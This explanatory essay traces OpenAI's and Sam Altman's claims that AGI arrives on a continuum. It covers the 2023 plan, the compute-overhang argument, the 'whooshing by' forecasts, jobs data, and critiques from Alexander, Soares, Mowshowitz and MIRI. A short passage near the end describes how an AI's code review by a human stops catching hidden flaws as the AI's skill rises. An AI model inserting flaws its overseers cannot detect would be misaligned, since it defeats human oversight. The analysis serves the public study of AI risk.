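# OpenAI's leaders on AGI as a gradual continuum rather than a single threshold

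## OpenAI's 2023 plan for a gradual transition to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually. Building it is central to the mission of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Since 2023, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have described AGI as one point on a continuum. They expect it to arrive unevenly, with systems far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Altman has since predicted that daily life will change little at first.

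OpenAI's early definition of AGI was closer to a threshold. OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In principle a system either does that or it doesn't, though OpenAI did not specify who would measure this or how. At the time OpenAI was still a nonprofit that wanted powerful AI to benefit everyone, as Jack Clark (2018), then its strategy and communications director, told Congress.

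Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at most important kinds of thinking. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A quick takeoff would most plausibly come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of the research. Some writers use "takeoff" for an earlier period. In a report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work, the bigger point of dispute is the time it takes AI to go from hugely useful but below human level to human level.

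Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing increasingly capable systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, traces the practice to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI hesitated to release in full. He now calls the worry behind that hesitation misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

### Continuous is not the same as gradual

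Much of the argument about OpenAI's position comes from treating continuous progress and a gradual transition as the same thing. Progress is continuous if it follows the trend projected from past data, while a transition is gradual if it is slow enough for people and institutions to adapt as it happens.

A quantity that doubles every year grows predictably, but after ten years it is 1,024 times as large, and the tenth year alone adds more than the first nine combined. If a parliament needs three years to write a law regulating that quantity and bring it into force, the quantity will be eight times as large when the law takes effect as when drafting began.

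AI has already produced cases like this. In 2014 one family of image generators could make poor black-and-white pictures of human faces, and by late 2018 its successors made nearly photorealistic ones. No single project leapt far ahead of the others. Conversely, one laboratory might jump years ahead of the trend, and if progress then stalled, society would have plenty of time to adjust.

Continuity helps engineers because they can learn a good deal about the next system from the last one. Gradualness helps legislatures, schools and labour markets, which need time to adapt whether or not progress is continuous. If AI starts to do the research itself, progress can be smooth relative to its inputs (computing power, data and research effort) but become very fast in calendar time.

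The usual terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff make all this less clear. Under one common definition, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen calls that line arbitrary and complains that people attach other, unstated assumptions to the word "slow", such as that the public will have recognized the danger by then.

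### What the plan wished for and what it forecast

Altman published "Planning for AGI and beyond" on OpenAI's website on February 24, 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. Several outsiders had read drafts, including people who thought OpenAI was endangering the world. The post defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is looser than the Charter's definition and leaves out economic value.

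Altman expected powerful AI to make everything else move faster, and he argued that it is better to adjust in steps. A gradual transition would give people and policymakers time to understand what is happening and experience the good and bad effects firsthand, economies time to adapt, and governments time to regulate. It would let society and AI "co-evolve", so that people work out what they want from the technology while mistakes still do fairly little harm. Releasing weaker systems first should also reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations, in which the first serious error cannot be corrected.

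The plan assumes that AI is hard to forecast. Altman wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes planning "in a vacuum" very difficult. In footnotes, OpenAI gives its own errors as examples: it had not expected scale to matter as much as it did, had believed it could raise enough money as a nonprofit, and had thought it should release everything it made, which it now considered wrong.

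All of that supports a wish: gradual is better than sudden. The forecast comes later in the post, where Altman wrote that the first AGI will be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Progress would probably carry on from there, possibly at the pace of the previous decade and for a long time. This is a claim about continuity. It gives no assurance that the change will be slow, and Altman drew the opposite conclusion from it, that the world could become "extremely different" and the risks "extraordinary". (In 2025 OpenAI would say that it "used to" expect a single discontinuous moment.)

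People who quote the continuum line tend to leave out its qualification, that an AGI able to speed up its own development might transform the world surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition started slowly, Altman wrote in OpenAI's post, "we expect it to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". Because he preferred a slow transition, he thought the groups building AGI would probably have to slow down together at critical moments.

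The qualification has since become something like a business plan. In 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI expects AI systems to carry out a significant portion of its research by March 2028.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of sudden and uncontrollable AI, reviewed the draft and later published his remarks beside the final text. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares (2023) agreed with the continuum passage and with the claim about fast final stages. But he wrote that releasing weak systems continuously would not smooth out the sharp changes he expected, which had little to do with anyone's release schedule. Altman had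 written in the draft of avoiding a "one shot" scenario, and changed this to minimising such scenarios in the published version. Soares thought that Altman had loosened the wording to admit more views without changing his own view.

The doubling example supports part of this objection. A laboratory that publishes every year shows the public one doubling at a time, while one that works in secret for three years shows it an eightfold jump. Iterative deployment prevents that jump, but it doesn't slow growth, and may speed it up if each release draws in more money and competitors. Most of the benefits on Altman's list, such as time to regulate and time to adapt the economy, depend on the growth rate.

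### The footnote on timelines and the compute overhang

In a footnote to OpenAI's post, Altman explained why the company was hurrying towards a transition it wanted to be gradual. He sorted possible futures by how long it would take to reach AGI (short or long timelines) and how quickly the first AGI would lead to much more powerful successors (slow or fast takeoff). "Many of us" at OpenAI, he wrote, thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

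Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. A compute overhang is processing power that existing methods leave unused but a new method could suddenly exploit. Suppose that chip performance per dollar doubles every two years and AI research stops for ten. When research resumes, a dollar buys 32 times as much computation, and the first competent group can use all five doublings at once. If research had continued, the gains would have arrived one doubling at a time, with time after each to study the result.

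Readers did not agree that this was what Altman meant. On LessWrong's copy of the post, *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, one commenter pointed out that companies in 2023 were nowhere near the limit of what they could spend on compute, so if AGI arrived soon, there would be a large overhang. The commenter then suggested that the claim could hold if "overhang" meant the gap between the compute used to build the first AGI and the much smaller amount that a better design, perhaps one found by the AGI, would need.

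Two outsiders gave the fullest defence of the idea, though they did not entirely believe it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) concedes that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be better still, if anyone could choose that, but argues that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western and most at least professing concern about safety, and training took so much hardware that everybody could see who was doing it. Later there might be more developers, who would be harder to identify and less inclined to cooperate.

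The defence also holds only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, since researchers can then experiment on powerful systems and governments can respond to something visible. A LessWrong commenter reasoned that losing a year now to regain half a year later is an even trade if the later time is worth twice as much. The commenter thought safety work done close to the danger was at least ten times as valuable as most of the work done so far, which makes the trade look attractive, but still judged that faster progress had become harmful on balance at around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Another reader replied to the two outsiders that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can choose only to accelerate.

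OpenAI's conduct has since made the overhang argument harder to defend. In early 2024, Altman was trying to raise money to vastly expand chip manufacturing. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* observed that, by Altman's reasoning a year earlier, more compute makes the transition more dangerous. A critic quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of that article's discussion thought the chip plan removed the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy. According to Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, the company now plans to spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure through 2030, less than half of what it first promised.

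A partial answer to the charge is that chips OpenAI buys and uses immediately do not sit idle, so in the narrow sense they add nothing to an overhang. But new factories increase the amount of hardware available to whoever finds the next big gain in efficiency, which was the danger the footnote described. When Altman defended purchases of "huge amounts of compute" in 2026, he cited universal prosperity and cheaper AI and did not mention the overhang.

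### The promises, and Scott Alexander's reply

Altman wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing systems shifted, for example because they were empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. The other safeguards in OpenAI's post are worded more as opinions than as pledges. Altman thought it important that efforts like OpenAI's submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and said more detail would follow that year. He thought it might at some point be important to have outside review before training begins, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute behind new models. He also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and thought major governments should have insight into the largest runs.

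He also pointed to a clause in the Charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The best-known response came within days from Scott Alexander (2023), a psychiatrist and blogger. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil issuing a superb statement on climate change. The company has consulted the leading environmentalists and will do everything they ask once climate change starts to be a real threat. An environmentalist would be touched, but would then wonder whether there is any single, noticeable moment when that threat begins, and whether the company plans to keep selling oil as usual until then. The question is especially awkward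 for Altman because he had promised to act differently "at some point" along a path that he himself described as a continuum.

Alexander recognized that the comparison with global warming was imperfect, since every extra half-degree of warming does harm, whereas GPT-3 hurt nobody. But he argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" by speeding up the whole field, which leaves fewer years for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which cut the time available from twenty years to eight, though Alexander suspected they had overreacted. He also noted that following the argument for gradualism literally would mean releasing one system, waiting until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then releasing another.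 But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was planning to release GPT-4 within months.

Alexander then set out the better arguments he guessed OpenAI had in mind. The first is that if careful developers have a two-year lead in the AI race, they should use it for caution later, when researchers can study dangerous systems, rather than now, when they can study only chatbots that behave rudely. The second repeats the overhang argument with invented IQ scores. Humanity might cope with an AI of IQ 200 but not one of IQ 1,000, so it should use up the easy algorithmic gains early. Getting from the first to the second would then require more hardware, which is slow to build and hard to hide. The last argument is that an early accident, frightening but survivable, might prompt governments to act while there was still time.

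None of them persuaded him. Leads in AI had disappeared within months, as Google, Facebook and Anthropic matched OpenAI's language models and small start-ups matched its image generator. The alignment researchers he spoke to already had more than enough to study. Every version of the plan also assumed that companies now racing each other would behave responsibly later, when they would have the most to lose from restraint. He considered the simpler possibility that OpenAI was an ordinary corporation issuing pleasant statements for ordinary reasons. He admitted that this was harder to dismiss after the recent collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had also talked well about doing good.

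Alexander still cautiously welcomed the plan. He thought critics should thank OpenAI, help turn its statements into real commitments, and hold the company to them. He called the Charter clause "a great start" but wanted firmer terms on who decides what counts as AGI, which rivals share OpenAI's values, and when the odds have passed one half.

OpenAI has since moved away from those specifics. Longterm Wiki's copy of *Planning for AGI and Beyond* shows that in October 2025 the company added a notice saying the post's description of OpenAI's structure, including the cap on investors' returns, was out of date. Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the principles Altman published in April 2026 contain no commitment to step aside for another project. Altman wrote instead that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments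 and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further", but he did not say what would trigger them.

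## Sam Altman's prediction that AGI will pass with little immediate effect

In the 2023 plan, Altman warned that AGI could make the world "extremely different". Within a year he was telling audiences to expect little change, at least at first. He has repeated this prediction ever since, but has altered it over time.

### From Davos to "whooshing by"

The prediction goes back at least to January 2024, when Altman spoke at the World Economic Forum. VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* (2024) quotes him calling AGI a "surprisingly continuous thing", with each year's model much better than the last. He predicted that "the world will freak out for two weeks" when AGI arrives, and that people will then go back to their lives. He also said, without giving a time frame, that AGI would change the world and jobs "much less than we all think". By May he had limited this claim to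 the short term. Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024) transcribes a talk at Stanford in which he expected less change than people think in the short term but more in the long term. He worried about whether society could work out a new social contract quickly enough.

Late in 2024, Altman said on Harry Stebbings's podcast, 20VC, that he expected AGI within five years and that it would have "surprisingly little" effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*. He compared it to the Turing test, which computers had passed without much changing. He imagined people saying in five years that "the AGI moment came and went", even as science moved at a "totally crazy" pace.

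In December 2024, Andrew Ross Sorkin of The New York Times interviewed Altman on stage at the DealBook Summit, in *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society*. Heath's article for The Verge, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, includes the most widely repeated remarks. Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less". He said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI had raised do not come "at the AGI moment", because there is "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. In the economy, he said, "maybe not that much changes" in the first couple of years, and then perhaps a lot does.

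In February 2025, Altman wrote in *Three Observations*, an essay on his blog, that "life will go on mostly the same in the short run" while the long-term changes would be huge. In June, in another blog essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it had brought little strangeness so far. He thought people get used to new things, so that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". Progress looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, he wrote, "but it's one smooth curve". He also expected "whole classes of jobs going away" and thought the 2030s would, in important ways, be wildly different from any earlier decade.

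In October 2025, Altman told the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that AGI would "go whooshing by" and prove "more continuous than we thought". The a16z transcript, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, also quotes him as expecting "some really strange or scary moments". OpenAI made the same forecast on November 6 in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), predicting that daily life will feel "surprisingly constant" because "the way we live has a lot of inertia".

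A month later, in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz at OpenAI's headquarters, Altman proposed agreeing that "AGI kinda went whooshing by" and that the world is in a "fuzzy period" in which more and more people think it has arrived. The interview was published as *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025), and Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes the passage. Altman regretted that nobody had defined AGI properly and, to avoid repeating the mistake, offered a candidate definition of superintelligence. A system would qualify when it could do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory.

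The last condition comes from chess. Altman recalled that after computers beat the best players, a person and a computer together were stronger than a computer alone for a while, but later the person only made the computer's play worse. He thought superintelligence in this sense was a long way off, and said that current models, unlike toddlers, could not notice that they had failed at a task, go away and learn it, and get it right the next day.

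### Three claims in one prediction

Altman predicts that no clear moment will mark the arrival of AGI, that its early effects will be small because people and institutions change slowly, and that its later effects will be very large. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

The claim that there will be no clear moment when AGI arrives has held up, but it had little chance of failing. No system, however capable, can produce a clear moment while people disagree about what AGI means. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recount in *AGI is not a milestone* that when OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement.

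That vagueness also makes the claim about early effects hard to test, because "the first couple of years" need a starting date. They end in December 2027 if counted from Altman's remark to Kantrowitz, but someone who thinks AGI has not yet arrived can keep expecting it to have little effect at first.

In *Three Observations*, Altman also predicted that some industries will change very little while science speeds up a great deal. AI's skills can be uneven too. The software agent he imagined in that essay would be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others", and OpenAI called today's systems "spikey" in its November post. Industries would change at different rates even if AI were equally good at everything. Advertising would change faster than surgery, for example, because surgeons need licences. A gap in AI's skills can also hold back an industry that is eager to use it. If AI does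 80% of someone's work instantly and can't do the rest, that person's output rises at most fivefold, because the remaining fifth takes as long as ever.

Habits and laws usually change slowly, so if they keep the early effects of AGI small, those effects should grow gradually. If the cause is skills that AI still lacks, the effects could grow abruptly. When AI goes from doing 80% of the work to 90%, the limit on productivity gains rises only from fivefold to tenfold, but going from 99% to 100% removes the limit.

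### Do the three rules imply a quiet start?

*Three Observations* takes its title from three rules about the economics of AI. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so raising spending from $1 million to $10 million buys the same improvement as raising it from $100 million to $1 billion. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. As intelligence rises in equal steps, its value to society grows "super-exponentially".

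The logarithmic relationship alone would discourage investors, because each step costs ten times as much as the last. Spending stays worthwhile only if value rises at least as fast. If each step multiplied value by five, OpenAI would eventually run at a loss, but if the multiples were ten, then twenty, then forty, its returns would improve as it spent more. Altman needs something like the second case to conclude that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He gives figures for falling prices but no measurement of the growth in value.

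A tenfold yearly fall in price compounds to a factor of 1,000 over three years, so a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $1. Moore's law, which Altman states as a doubling every eighteen months, gives a factor of four over the same period. OpenAI's November post puts the yearly fall at fortyfold, which compounds to 64,000 and would bring the same task below two cents. Altman wrote that the price per token, the small chunk of text by which AI companies bill, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If that took eighteen months, the price fell about 28-fold a year, which is closer to fortyfold than to tenfold.

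The logarithm rule supports the idea that no clear moment will mark AGI, since ability that rises smoothly with spending has no obvious threshold. The value rule supports large effects later. Neither supports "little immediate effect", and falling prices count against it, if anything, because Altman adds that they "lead to much more use". To predict a quiet start, he also has to assume that something other than price holds adoption back.

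Altman has given examples of this from OpenAI and from his own work. When Cowen asked in October 2025 why OpenAI had not built itself a new internal tool that seemed within reach, Altman answered, "people get stuck in their own ways of doing things", according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He told Kantrowitz that he still mostly ran his working day as he had before, though he knew he could use AI far more.

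In the same conversation, Altman amended the 2023 footnote on timelines and takeoff by adding a third dimension, the size of the capability overhang, which is the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. He had assumed that if models were valuable, the world would quickly learn how to use them, and he had been wrong. Unused capability may carry the same risk as the compute overhang in that footnote. If someone builds products that firms can adopt without reorganizing, several years of delayed change could happen at once.

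### The Turing test as a precedent

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. For decades, people talked about it as the great milestone of AI. Then machines passed at least the popular version of the test, and by Altman's account people were agitated for a week or two and then carried on as usual.

The calm after AI passed the Turing test is weak evidence about what would follow AGI. The test measures only whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and nobody's wages depended on the result. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, so an employer who could buy it would have a reason to act the same day.

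Narayanan and Kapoor go further. They argue that whether AI outperforms people at most paid work is a fact about the world, not the AI system, so testing a model in a laboratory can't settle it. It depends partly on what people allow. For example, no AI can fully replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run large trials on patients. If they are right, AGI in the Charter's sense can't arrive without changing working life, because its arrival would consist of that change. Altman's forecast makes sense only with a looser definition, such as the one in *Three Observations*, where AGI tackles "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields".

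Altman said on the a16z podcast that his personal equivalent of the Turing test had always been AI doing science, which he called "a real change to the world".

### The evidence on usage and jobs

Many people use the technology. *OpenAI's Altman* (McKay, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had over 300 million weekly users in December 2024. By the time of the a16z interview ten months later, it had 800 million, about a tenth of the world's population.

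Results have come more slowly. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France, the central bank, early in 2026. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all firms that size, had seen productivity gains. Firms expected larger gains and somewhat fewer jobs over the next three years.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job loss associated with AI in the United States through June 2026. But a national total can hide a large effect on a small group, and they looked closely at one such group, people starting their careers.

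The economists used payroll records covering millions of Americans to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed ones. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and rose by about 10% in the other, leaving the exposed group 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and firms seemed to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The economists don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it emerged before generative AI was widely used, and it appears smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

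The French Treasury, DG Trésor, also reported an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, which it thought could be linked to AI. It found that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, though firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Statistics Canada was more sceptical that AI was affecting young people's employment. MoneySense reported its conclusion in November 2026 under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

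None of these studies found that AI had caused a general loss of jobs. They differ mainly over how much of young people's trouble in the job market AI explains. DG Trésor judged that research could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

Altman's claim of small early effects holds for the workforce as a whole but looks doubtful for people entering it. Social inertia may not explain the small overall effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge and grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. This pattern is at least as consistent with AI having uneven skills as with society being slow to change its habits.

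### Whether the bar moved, and how long the quiet lasts

Heath objected that Altman had weakened the definition of AGI. OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they had once called AGI. Heath also saw a motive, since OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time effectively let OpenAI out once it declared AGI but had no such clause for superintelligence.

Altman can reply that there was never a fixed bar to lower. He had said at Davos that nobody agreed any more on what AGI meant, and in January 2025 he called it "a very sloppy term" in a Bloomberg interview summarized in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. In a footnote to *Three Observations*, he denied that he intended to reinterpret the Microsoft agreement. This reply is a better answer to the charge of bad faith than to the complaint that his forecast has become too easy to satisfy. His definition of superintelligence is also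 very demanding. A system that could do most paid work but couldn't govern better than a president with AI advisers would count only as AGI, which he says has already passed. Much of the disruption people expected from AGI could therefore happen before any system met his definition of superintelligence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, objected in 2025 to Altman's comparison of AI with the transistor, a discovery that spread into almost everything and that hardly anyone thinks about. He thought the comparison treated AGI as a uniform commodity, as if its ability would settle at "roughly human". He argued that nothing would keep it at that level, and that even among humans it matters a good deal which person you get.

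Altman's prediction doesn't require AI to stop at human level, and he predicted a long continuation beyond it. It does require that continuation to last longer than people take to adapt. Mowshowitz allowed that people might barely notice the first AGI-level product, so the two mainly disagree about how long the period of little visible effect would last. *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay by Altman, partly supports Mowshowitz. It described AI's contribution to AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and considered what would follow if a decade's research took a year, or a month. Two years would then contain 20 or 240 years of research, and society would still be getting used to AGI when something far more powerful arrived.

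Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", expect the period of little effect after AGI to last much longer than Altman does. They agree with him that AGI has no threshold and will bring no sudden shock. They argue that it will differ in this from the atomic bomb, whose builders knew at once that they had succeeded and whose effects were immediate. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganize, and laws had to catch up. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, though it was remarkable for continuing for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor are also uncertain that AGI will eventually transform the economy. Altman expects the largest gains in science, but they doubt that a shortage of new findings is what holds science back.

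Altman's best answer is that AI could do some of the adapting itself. An agent that uses a firm's existing software as an employee would, and talks to colleagues in ordinary language, requires less reorganization than electric motors did. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of such drop-in replacements for workers. The French survey partly supports both views. Two-thirds of firms took up generative AI within three and a half years of ChatGPT's launch, which is very fast, but few have benefited much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and want early warning systems for it.

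In a November 2025 post, OpenAI describes two possible futures without choosing between them. In the first, the "normal technology" view, people have time to adapt and ordinary policy should work. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI doubts that typical regulation could do much in that case, and it would want to work closely with several governments. Daily life might feel equally constant in the early years of either future.

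## OpenAI's 2025 argument that gradual progress makes deployment safer

In March 2025, OpenAI argued that if AGI is one system in a long series, releasing each system to the public helps make the next one safe. It made this argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of the principles behind its safety work.

### The argument in steps

OpenAI compares two ways AGI could come about. In one, AI systems solve only toy problems until, at a single moment, they become able to change the world. A developer who expects this can learn little directly from today's systems, because the world-changing system will be so different from them. The developer can only practice for it by treating weak systems as if they were much more dangerous than they look. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2, the 2019 language model that it at first declined to release for fear of malicious use.

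In OpenAI's gradual view of progress, the first AGI is "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Because each system is a fair guide to its successor, developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI thinks laboratory experiments can't teach everything, so developers must also learn from real use. Releasing systems also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI therefore concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

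OpenAI's second example is ChatGPT, whose release it calls a Rorschach test for the field. People who expected a sudden jump thought the release set back safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

But gradual progress makes deployment safer only if lessons about safety carry over from one system to the next, and if developers learn things from release that they can't learn from private testing. A carmaker whose cars improve a little every year, for example, can still learn how safe each one is by crash-testing it before selling it.

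OpenAI qualifies the assumption that lessons carry over from one model to the next. It describes insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive", and warns against assuming that current methods produce well-behaved systems by default. At the time, it was getting used to a new kind of model that works through a problem in a written "chain of thought" before answering.

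OpenAI also acknowledged that a future model's risks might become unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case, it would probably test the model in secure settings, and might offer it only to trusted users or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. These measures all limit who can use a model once it exists, and the statement describes no situation in which OpenAI would decide not to build the model. OpenAI set out its criteria for deployment in a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework.

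### Whether OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it "used to view" AGI as a discontinuous moment, without saying when it stopped. It must have stopped at least two years earlier, because Altman's 2023 plan already called the first AGI a point along a continuum. The 2025 statement kept the idea of a continuum. Its main difference from the plan is that it dropped Altman's warning that the final stages could go very quickly.

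The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observed that learning from released products suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but doesn't make it wrong.

The Decoder also reported an objection from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. OpenAI had released a smaller version of GPT-2 first, and Brundage argued that this gradual release was already iterative deployment. He said many safety experts had appreciated the caution, given what people knew at the time.

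If Brundage is right, OpenAI has no example of how it behaved under the old view, because GPT-2 was the only one it gave. A staged release makes sense whether one expects sudden or gradual progress, so it is poor evidence of which one OpenAI expected. Altman's own account also supports Brundage's position, since it traces iterative deployment to the hesitation over GPT-2.

OpenAI has since softened the passage. In the version that Mowshowitz (2025) quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate" and said it "didn't release the model". The page now uses "outsized" instead and adds "initially". The revised history is more accurate, but OpenAI still doesn't concede that the delay was sensible.

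Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 looked silly only in hindsight. In 2019, critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once for anyone to download, after which OpenAI could not have recalled it. GPT-2 did no great harm, but nobody knew that beforehand, and a staged release was a way to find out while OpenAI could still withdraw the model.

He found the ChatGPT example no better. In his view, ChatGPT mattered mostly because it set off a rush of spending on AI, brought in money and attention for OpenAI, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Those effects could be good or bad for safety, but they would have been much the same whether or not progress was continuous. Scott Alexander had made a similar complaint about chatbots in 2023.

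### A predictable upheaval

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose Nate Soares had reviewed the 2023 plan, published a reply in a series whose pieces speak only for their individual authors. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* says it is unclear what OpenAI meant by "continuous". If OpenAI meant that progress would stay on trend, the reply argues, the trend could still lead to an upheaval, and being able to predict an upheaval doesn't make it safe or justify relying on trial and error. If OpenAI meant "slow and gradual", the writer thought this would contradict OpenAI's own forecast, which the reply summarizes as "centuries of change will be compressed into a few years".

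OpenAI wrote that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's world differs from that of the 1500s, and that it expects the transformation "to start within a few years". It didn't forecast how long the transformation would take, which could be five years or a hundred.

So the contradiction isn't there, at least not in the form the MIRI writer describes, but a weaker version of the objection still holds. If the world changed as much in fifty years as it has since the 1500s, it would be changing roughly ten times as fast, which few people would call slow. OpenAI's argument requires each stage to last long enough for people to learn from it and act on what they learn, but the statement gives no estimate of how long that is.

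The MIRI writer also objected to "embracing uncertainty", which OpenAI lists first among its principles and explains as learning from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The writer compared this to a 1954 advertisement in which the tobacco industry questioned the statistics on lung cancer, and a 1997 one in which Mobil said science could not yet settle what drives global warming. The comparison is harsh, because OpenAI doesn't deny the danger and even mentions "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". But the writer has a point about the burden of proof, since not knowing whether an experiment will be catastrophic is normally a reason to postpone it.

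A more damaging objection is that OpenAI already knew of one safety lesson that would not carry over. In 2023 the company announced that its existing alignment techniques, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, would not scale to superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The 2025 statement gives AI-written critiques that help people notice a model's mistakes as an example of a method that does scale. The MIRI writer pointed out that this research came out in June 2022, a year before the company's warning. OpenAI answered in 2025 that greater intelligence can be used to align superintelligence, though it admitted that this is "not yet proven".

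### Smooth progress and failing safeguards

Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that AGI has no sharp boundary, and he didn't expect AI to go overnight from being almost useless to improving itself. But he objected that precautions can stop working between one model and the next, or stop matching the threat, even when progress looks smooth.

Suppose a programmer reviews all the code an AI writes. The AI's skill rises by a tenth every year, while the programmer's stays the same. For several years the review catches every serious flaw, and everyone grows more confident in it. Then the AI becomes good enough to write flaws the programmer can't see. Its skill grew at the same rate that year as before, but the review is now nearly worthless, and nobody could have predicted that from its good record.

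Mowshowitz expected safety methods to fail worst when the stakes were highest, because the abilities that defeat a safety method also make its failure more dangerous. He thought several jumps had already happened, and named GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible examples. This list is weaker evidence than the argument about safeguards because it rests on how new the releases felt.

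He still supported iterative deployment for the models of 2025, with proper precautions. He thought a company could be bolder if it kept the model on its own servers, where it has better options when something goes wrong. But he considered the practice good only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI's statement devotes much more space to how a release can improve the next model than to how it could show that the next model should wait.

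### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that make the claim of continuity easier to test. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, released its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts.

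Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each position in a text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better.

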